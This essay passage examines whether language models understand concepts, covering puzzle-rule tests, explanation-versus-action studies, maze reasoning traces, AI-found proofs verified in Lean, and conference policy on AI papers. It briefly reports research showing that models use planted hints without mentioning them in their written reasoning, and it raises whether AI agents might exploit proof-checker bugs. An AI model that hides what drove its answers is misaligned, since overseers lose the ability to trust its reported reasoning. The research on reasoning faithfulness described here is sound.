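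For each puzzle, they added five tasks. The model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether five pairs of grids followed it, create a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

The five models tested, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63% to 89% of 400 published puzzles in the ordinary way. They passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58% of those puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of 50 new ones. So models from 2026 were still better at solving a problem than at using its rule in other ways, although newer models have since come out.

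Part of that drop is arithmetic. A model that passed each task 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Beger and colleagues also retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it did each of the five tasks once, compared with 20.2% when it did a single task five times. So most of the failures seem to come from general unreliability, and only a small part from switching between tasks.

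They also report that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. On the published puzzles, when a model's program was correct but its answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. But a program that captures the rule gives right answers, so a wrong answer will almost always disagree with it. The figure shows that a model can write down a rule and then misapply it, but not that this happens often.

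Stating the rule was easy for haikus, but it was one of the hardest tasks on the new puzzles. The models wrote a correct program for only 6% to 25% of the puzzles, but worked backwards correctly for 29% to 71%. This comparison is a little unfair, because the program had to work on many grids and the backwards answer on only one. Still, it suggests that the models' near-perfect definitions in the Potemkin study relied heavily on definitions people had already written.

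Familiar knowledge can also interfere when a model applies a rule. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tests Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in worlds with invented laws. In a typical failure, the model correctly named the invented law of decay but calculated with a formula from ordinary physics. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar error in answers to questions about what people believe, where models sometimes relied on what is true instead of what the person could know. People make this mistake too, as teachers often do when they overestimate what beginners know.

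### Faster programs and wrong explanations

A correct explanation can come with a failed action, but the reverse also happens. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had Claude Opus 4.5 improve two kinds of system. In each round, Claude saw measurements, explained what was limiting the system, chose a change and received the results.

The first system was a compiler, which turns a program's source code into instructions for the processor. Claude could choose from 12 settings, such as one that makes the processor handle several numbers at once. Claude saw only three indirect measurements, including how often the processor failed to find data in its cache, a small, fast memory. The second system was a small network that learned to classify images. Claude could make 24 changes to how the network learned, and could see directly whether the network's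 errors were shrinking and its training was stable.

In each round, Chacón Sartori counted the action as successful if the result improved, and the explanation as correct if the measurements changed as predicted. For instance, if Claude said that a lower learning rate would make training more stable, and training did become more stable, the explanation counted as correct.

| System | Successful actions | Correct explanations | Difference |
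|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Learning network | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

The difference between the two systems is 31 − (−30), or 61 percentage points. In one compiler test, Claude said that processing several numbers at once would reduce cache misses. The program did run faster, but the miss rate stayed between 22.17% and 22.18%. In one round with the learning network, Claude correctly identified why training had become unstable, but its fix raised the error on new images from 0.77 to 1.17.

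The scoring favours explanations in the second system, because a lower learning rate makes each adjustment smaller and often steadies training whether or not the explanation identified the real problem. With the compiler, a correct explanation would get no credit if none of the three measurements captured the cause. Chacón Sartori acknowledges that the score is only a substitute for finding the true cause.

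The successful actions also have problems. The best speed-up in the cache example was only about 1.3%. In an additional compiler experiment, the success rate was 33% with the last five rounds visible to Claude and 20% with the last ten, both well below the main figure of 72%. Chacón Sartori doesn't explain the difference.

The 95% confidence interval for the swing runs from 33 to 91 points. It excludes zero, so the two systems probably differ, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Chacón Sartori attributes the difference to Claude relying on general knowledge when it can't observe causes directly, and on the measurements when it can. But the systems also differ in how many changes were available and how much advice about them exists. With only one system of each kind, the experiment can't separate these causes. A better test would use a single system and hide some of the measurements.

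The compiler result is still plausible, because programmers have written about such settings for decades. If the training text often recommends a setting for simple loops, a model can choose it successfully and add a standard explanation that is wrong in this case. The model doesn't need to simulate the processor, because the people who wrote the advice had already tested what works.

People show both mismatches too. Doctors can diagnose diseases they can't cure, and craftsmen can do things they can't explain. Chacón Sartori also mentions a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people explain their choices with plausible reasons that don't match what influenced them. So a mismatch between words and actions isn't enough to show that a system lacks a model of the subject.

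The extended reasoning modes of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reduced the mismatch from 50% of cases to 20%, but the programs didn't run any faster. Chacón Sartori didn't test later models.

### Counting pulleys

Counting pulleys is a clearer case of a heuristic that can pass for understanding. The mechanical advantage of a pulley system is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. Suppose a rope runs from the ceiling, under a pulley attached to the weight, and up to someone's hand. Two stretches of rope share the load, so the mechanical advantage is 2. Passing the rope over a second pulley on the ceiling lets the person pull down instead of up, but neither this pulley nor a third that only redirects the rope changes the mechanical advantage. Someone who counted pulleys would answer 1, 2 and 3 for these systems, although the correct answer is always 2.

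Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, 810 such diagrams as drawing code rather than pictures. The true values ranged from 1 to 5, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The models were right 23% to 26% of the time.

Their answers still tended to rise with the true value, and the number of pulleys was the best predictor of them. The models largely ignored irrelevant details such as rope thickness and ceiling height, and seemed to ignore decoy pulleys that weren't part of the system. GPT-4o, the most accurate model, also appeared to take some account of how the parts were arranged.

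In a second experiment, the models were given a working system and one with the same parts in random places, and had to say which had the greater mechanical advantage. The models did well, with an F1 score of 0.8, where 1 is perfect. In a third experiment, the parts of the non-working system were connected but transferred no force to the weight. The score fell to 0.46, which Robertson and Wolff consider no better than guessing.

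The models could distinguish a pulley system from a jumble of parts, but they couldn't trace the force through the rope. The strong standard for a model of the subject requires this, because the network would have to compute what happens to the weight when someone pulls. The pulley count may satisfy the weak standard for one property of the system, as the mood neuron did for reviews, but nobody examined these models' internals to check.

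The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones might do much better. Robertson and Wolff also didn't test people, many of whom would struggle to imagine a pulley system from a page of code.

### Reasoning steps from the wrong maze

Users often read a reasoning model's written steps as a record of how it reached its answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the steps need to make sense at all. The group includes Subbarao Kambhampati, who credits the success of language models largely to approximate retrieval. They used mazes because a program can check every step.

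The mazes had 30 × 30 cells, and the steps came from a standard search method called A\*. For each cell that it reaches, A\* calculates

f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. It always explores the cell with the lowest f next. Suppose the start is at (1, 1) and the goal at (4, 3). Moving right to (2, 1) gives g = 1 and h = 4, so f = 5. Moving left to (0, 1) gives g = 1 and h = 6, so f = 7. A\* therefore tries the right-hand cell first. The written steps record each cell that the search adds to its list or finishes exploring, along with its two numbers.

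The team trained networks with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some learned from mazes and routes alone. Others also learned to write the correct A\* steps before the route. For a third group, the team shuffled the steps among the mazes, so each maze had its own correct route but steps from an unrelated maze. Those steps often start in the wrong place and go through walls.

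The table shows the percentage of new mazes in which each network found a valid route. The team used two kinds of training maze, one without loops and one with randomly placed walls.

| Training | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Caves with open areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free mazes, routes only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Loop-free mazes, correct steps | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free mazes, unrelated steps | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
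| Random walls, correct steps | 56.2 | 19.9 | 62.1 |
| Random walls, unrelated steps | 89.1 | 29.0 | 95.4 |

Training on unrelated steps worked about as well as training on correct ones, and sometimes much better. Networks trained on unrelated steps wrote invalid steps every time, so they can't have found their routes by following those steps.

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that reasoning steps can improve a network's answers without meaning anything, but they don't establish why. Each extra token may help by giving the network another pass through its layers before it answers. Or steps from the wrong maze may still contain useful information, such as which cells are adjacent and the distances between cells. Researchers could separate these explanations by training a network with filler text of the same length that contains no coordinates.

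In a smaller experiment, the team replaced only some of the steps with unrelated ones. Accuracy fell and then rose again as the share of unrelated steps increased. *Position* (2025), a related paper, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than what the steps mean. A network that gets correct steps only some of the time can't learn to rely on them or to ignore them.

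The team then rewarded the networks for correct routes without checking the steps, as developers often do when training reasoning models. For the network trained on random walls with correct steps, the share of valid routes rose from 56% to 89%, but among the valid routes, the share with fully valid steps fell from 81% to 43%. The network trained on loop-free mazes also improved, and its steps stayed about 98% valid on mazes of that kind. So rewarding only answers can weaken the link between steps and answers, but doesn't always.

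### Why the maze result may not extend to large models

The same team's experiment with Qwen3-8B, a much larger language model already trained on ordinary text, gives the clearest reason for caution. The team fine-tuned the model on loop-free mazes, with any reasoning steps written in plain English. On new mazes of that kind, it found a valid route 99.7% of the time after training on routes alone, 100% with correct steps and 98% with unrelated steps. On mazes with long corridors, the corresponding figures were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%.

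Valmeekam and colleagues see these results as largely consistent with their main finding, because the model trained with unrelated steps did far better than it had before fine-tuning. But it did no better than the model trained on routes alone, so the unrelated steps apparently added nothing. Correct steps removed almost all the errors on mazes with long corridors, though training on routes alone worked best in the caves. The team notes that Qwen may have seen mazes in its earlier training.

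In the main experiment, a network trained on unrelated steps had to learn to find routes without using the steps' content, but this doesn't show that a network trained on useful steps ignores them too. To test that, experimenters would have to change the steps while the network is writing them and see whether the route changes, the same logic as editing the board inside Othello-GPT.

In *Thought Anchors*, Paul Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model replace single sentences in its written reasoning and continue from there. Some sentences strongly affected the final answer, especially those that set out a plan or reconsidered earlier work. In such cases, the content of the steps matters as well as their number.

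As described earlier, GPT-5 did better on reversed questions when it could reason first, which also suggests that written steps change answers. This is weaker evidence that the content of the steps matters, because the maze networks improved with steps unrelated to the problem.

Reasoning steps can affect an answer and still leave out part of what produced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answers in the questions they gave models. The models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. People also leave out influences on their decisions, sometimes because they aren't aware of them, so an omission doesn't mean the rest of the reasoning had no effect.

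Psychologists partly avoid this problem by asking people to think aloud while they work instead of explaining themselves afterwards. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) compares 630 such remarks by ten chemistry students with what GPT-4.1 wrote when asked to continue as a beginner. After a student said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 wrote a full step-by-step solution. It also gave the students, on average, a 69% chance of getting the next step right, but they succeeded about 36% of the time. Its estimate rose to 83% when it had more information about the problem.

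Borchers and colleagues suggest that this happens because the training text contains many polished solutions by experts and few of the hesitations that come before them. If so, tidy reasoning is partly a style that models have learned from people, and we can learn little from it about how a model reached its answer. But GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, and the prompt was very simple, so other models or more detailed instructions might simulate beginners more realistically.

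For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the steps describe what happened inside the network. A wrong turn in a maze is wrong however the network came to write it, and a program can check each step of a formal mathematical proof without knowing how the network produced it.

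## New mathematical proofs, checked by computer

In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and proof-checking programs verified many of the proofs step by step. Nobody had found these proofs before, so the systems can't simply have copied them from their training text. OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n^(9/4). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that many specialists had been extremely confident that the exponent was 2. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct.

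An AI research system's proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which became public in November 2026, is more informative for our question. It is short enough to read, and outside experts have understood it.

### A dial with many switches

Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know when a quantum computer can answer a question with exponentially fewer looks at its input than an ordinary computer. The known examples rely on a rare pattern in the input, such as the hidden repetition that Peter Shor's quantum algorithm uses to factor numbers. The conjecture implies that no exponential saving is possible for yes-or-no questions about random strings of 0s and 1s, which almost never have such a pattern.

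It does so through a statement about polynomials. After T looks, the probability that a quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits of the string. Its degree is at most 2T, and its value stays between 0 and 1. Physical Superintelligence (PSI), the startup that built the research system, compares such a polynomial to a dial wired to switches. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example with four switches, each 0 or 1:

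f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a switch is the squared change in the dial's reading from flipping it, averaged over all settings. Flipping x₄ always moves the dial by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ moves the dial by 0.2, but only when x₂ is on, so its influence is 0.04 × ½ = 0.02. The same reasoning gives 0.02 for x₂ and 0.01 for x₃.

Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that some switch always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of the reading and d is the degree. Turturean (2026) proves this with the power 7 in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*. In the example, v is 0.0725 and d is 2, so the theorem guarantees an influence of only about 8 × 10⁻¹¹, but the guarantee would be the same with a billion switches. A majority vote shows why the guarantee has to depend on the degree. With 101 voters, each one decides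 the result only about 8% of the time, and that share falls towards zero as voters are added. This is consistent with the theorem because a majority vote among many people is a polynomial of high degree.

An ordinary computer can then imitate the quantum one by reading the most influential bit, fixing its value and repeating until the dial hardly moves. By Turturean's calculation, it can estimate the probability to within ε on all but a fraction δ of strings with at most

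(4T)⁸ / (ε¹⁴ × δ⁸)

looks. This number is far too large to be practical, but doubling T multiplies it by only 256. If the number of looks had to grow as 2^T, going from 50 to 100 would multiply it by about 10¹⁵.

The theorem is narrower than some reports suggested. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that it has no effect on Shor's algorithm and rules out a kind of speedup most researchers didn't expect to exist.

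### How the system found the proof

David Turturean of PSI chose the problem and built the research system, which ran many copies of a non-public Anthropic model. The copies searched for existing ideas, proposed and tested new ones, and supervised one another. Early on they brought in several published inequalities, including one by David Reimer, and set out to find a version for fractional certificates.

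A certificate is a set of bits that determines a yes-or-no answer regardless of the other bits. If three people vote and all say yes, any two votes settle the result, so the certificate has size 2. A fractional certificate gives each bit a weight, chosen so that any set of changes that reverses the answer has a total weight of at least 1. Reversing a unanimous vote takes at least two changes, so a weight of ½ on each vote is enough, and the total weight is 1.5. In a two-to-one vote, either person on the winning side could reverse the result alone, so each of their votes needs a weight of 1, and the total weight is 2.

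The central step of the proof is an inequality between these costs and influence:

largest influence ≥ 4 × A × B

A is the average of 1/cost over all inputs, counting inputs whose answer is no as zero, and B is the same with yes and no swapped. Among the eight ways three people can vote, one is a unanimous yes and three are two to one for yes. So A = (1/1.5 + 3 × 1/2) / 8, or 0.27, and by symmetry B is also 0.27. The inequality guarantees an influence of at least 0.29. The actual influence is 0.5, because each vote decides the result whenever the other two disagree.

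Other researchers had already shown that low-degree polynomials have small fractional certificates. With some work to convert a continuous value into yes-or-no questions, that result and the inequality together imply that some bit is influential. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) say they know of no earlier proof of the inequality, even for ordinary certificates.

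The system wrote its first complete proof, which had a power of 22, on the third day. When Turturean's team asked for further work on open problems, the system reduced the power to 11 and then to 7. The timeline in Turturean's paper also shows that the system proposed the central inequality before any of the other main steps, and proved it only after it had some of those steps.

An earlier plan by Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang also used fractional certificates, but it depended on an inequality that they could only conjecture. Turturean's paper gives a counterexample to that inequality, so the system couldn't have completed the proof by following the plan as published.

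Blanc and colleagues, four researchers at MIT and Stanford, had proved a special case of the result in August. They worked through the new proof with some help from Anthropic's public models and published a simpler version within days of PSI's announcement. Around the same time, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) gave another proof that needs only a special case of the new inequality. So people could separate the argument into parts and use one of them in another proof, which would be hard if the argument were just a long calculation that happened to work.

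Other AI proofs have been much harder to follow, so a system can evidently find a valid proof and explain it badly. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that when OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and many of its citations irrelevant.

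### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. This proof has three lines:

```
theorem waterloo (arrived held lost : Prop) (h1 : arrived → held) (h2 : held → lost) (h3 : arrived) : lost := by
  have h4 : held := h1 h3
  exact h2 h4
```

The first line introduces three statements: the Prussians arrived, Wellington's line held, and Napoleon lost. It then assumes that if the Prussians arrived, the line held (h1), that if the line held, Napoleon lost (h2), and that the Prussians arrived (h3). The conclusion, that Napoleon lost, comes after the last colon. The second line applies h1 to h3 and names the result h4, and the third applies h2 to h4. If the third line were "exact h2 h3", Lean would reject the proof, because h2 applies only to a proof that the line held, and h3 proves only that the Prussians arrived.

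Lean breaks longer proofs into elementary steps too, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Because the kernel enforces every logical constraint, the language model that writes the proofs can be wrong 999 times in 1,000 and still produce a theorem we can trust.

However, the certificate covers only what the code states. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, advises readers to run several tests on AI-written code before they trust it. According to a passage from the post, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code was a lesser result from the same paper. For the Aaronson-Ambainis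 conjecture, the Lean code covers both Turturean's main theorem and the version that Aaronson and Ambainis originally stated.

The kernel can also contain mistakes. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in bugs found in Lean and other checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers now encourage people to run proofs through several independent checkers, and Breitner wrote one that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, whose title mocks the 2021 slogan, reports that so far several AI results without Lean certificates have needed retraction, but none with them have.

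### Five thousand attempts

If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being valid, the chance of at least one valid proof in 5,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and the checker picks it out. To someone who saw only that proof, the system would look like a very good mathematician.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead that the model has a 1 in 500 chance on half the problems and no chance on the others, because it lacks an idea they need. The average is still 1 in 1,000, but 5,000 attempts will solve only about half the problems, and more attempts won't help.

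Nor does the checker explain where a success rate of 1 in 1,000 comes from. Take a proof of 1,000 tokens, and suppose that ten of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary would be acceptable at each point. Random text would then be valid with probability

(10 / 50,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻³⁶⁹⁹

5,000 attempts improve the odds by less than four of those 3,699 powers of ten. To reach odds of 1 in 1,000, the generator has to choose an acceptable token more than 99% of the time, so it must satisfy nearly all the constraints by itself.

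A checker can contribute more if it gives feedback during the proof. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right once in 100 tries. The chance of getting the whole proof right in one attempt is 10⁻⁴⁰, but if the checker confirms each step before the model moves on, the proof takes about 2,000 tries on average. In the PSI run, the system wrote its first complete proof before checking it in Lean. That suggests the model's own tests and criticism did much of the filtering, although Aaronson doesn't know how much the research system contributed compared with the model inside it.

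### Training on tasks a program can check

Developers can also use a checker during training. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works like the last stage of GPT-1900's training, except that a program, not a language model, scores each attempt 1 or 0. When that program is Lean, the score depends only on whether the proof is valid.

If each proof has 20 steps and the model gets each step right 71% of the time, about 0.1% of its proofs will be valid. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, 12% will be valid. A 99.3% chance of at least one valid proof would then take about 39 attempts instead of 5,000. After training, the model's parameters encode more of the constraints that the checker had enforced.

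This kind of training works only if some attempts succeed, because a model learns nothing when every attempt scores 0. The model's first successes depend on what it has learned from people's writing. Slides titled *Lean* describe Mathlib, a library of more than 200,000 theorems that people built in Lean, as the dataset that every AI mathematics system trains on.

The evidence from 2025 on what else models learn from training on checkable tasks is mixed. In the maze experiments, rewarding correct routes made one network better at finding them, but its written steps became less valid. Lean checks every step of a formal proof, so invalid steps can't pass there, but they can still appear in the prose around it. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained largely on checkable tasks, contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3 in the Potemkin study but did worse at editing examples. So this training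 doesn't automatically improve every use of a concept.

The proofs of 2026 show that AI systems can now go well beyond problems with known answers. But the proofs aren't controlled experiments, so it's hard to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of larger models, better research systems and more attempts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Even if this prediction is right, it covers only subjects that have a test.

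### Command of the subject or guided search

On one reading, the Aaronson-Ambainis proof shows command of the subject. The system chose a useful goal, proved an inequality that experts didn't know, and improved its own result twice. Copying the literature would have led it to Lovett and Zhang's false conjecture, just as copying the prevailing opinion on matrix multiplication would have led OpenAI's system to an exponent of 2.

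The other reading is that the system searched, guided by learned patterns. It started from other people's inequalities, as models solving slope problems start from worked examples. Many copies tried many ideas, and the published proof is the one that worked. Human direction may also matter. Marcus (2026) stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude* that an exceptional mathematician guided Claude for months. But human direction can't be the general explanation, since most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

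These readings conflict less than they seem to. Mathematicians also search, borrow inequalities and throw away most of what they try. If learned patterns make a long proof findable in a few thousand attempts, they must capture a great deal about how the objects in it behave. It is harder to tell whether the model itself keeps those relations consistent, or whether the system does so by using many copies of the model and an outside checker.

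Nobody has reported looking inside the model for representations of certificates or influence, so the weak standard remains untested. To test the strong standard, we could remove an assumption and ask the model, without Lean or further search, which steps still hold. Blanc and colleagues point out that the proof uses the low-degree assumption only once, to show that certificates are small. Without it, the rest of the proof still shows that any bounded function with small certificates has an influential bit. A model that understands the argument should give this answer immediately, and should answer correctly when we remove other assumptions that no published commentary discusses.

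### Papers their authors can't explain

The people who submit AI-generated proofs may not understand them either. This worries the committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading theoretical computer science conference. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without knowing the area or why the problems matter. Such authors probably couldn't answer basic questions after a talk.

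For its 2027 meeting, STOC limits authors to five submissions each, publishes submissions with the authors' names and lets everyone use language models. Authors must also submit a video in which at least one of them explains the paper. The video should spend 20 to 30 minutes on the key ideas and difficulties, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, and STOC's public list has 1,665.

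The rules separate evidence that a theorem is true from evidence that its author understands why. A good proof used to provide both. A video is a reasonable test of a person's understanding, but it would be a weaker test of a language model's, because a model can give a correct definition and then fail to apply it.

### History has no kernel

Lean checks only that a proof's conclusion follows from its assumptions, so it would still accept the Waterloo proof if the Prussians had never arrived. Historians argue mainly about the assumptions. Logic alone can't settle whether Wellington's line would have held without the Prussians, because that depends on the facts of the battle.

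Repeated attempts lose most of their value without a reliable checker. Suppose a model writes 5,000 explanations of Napoleon's defeat, five of which are excellent. A judge that accepts all five, but also 1% of the rest, will accept about 55, of which only 9% are excellent. Training on the judge's verdicts would mostly reinforce whatever made the other 50 convincing. On the Polish history exams, essays that argued for the wrong side scored almost exactly as well as those that argued for the right side, so training on those marks would do little to teach a model to choose the right side.

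Programs can check some parts of a historical argument, such as dates, sums in account books, and whether a quotation appears in its source. Training a language model on these checks could make its writing about history more accurate and perhaps more consistent. To choose between two explanations that fit all the dates, it would still rely on what it had learned from historians, or on a model of the subject that a proof checker can't test.
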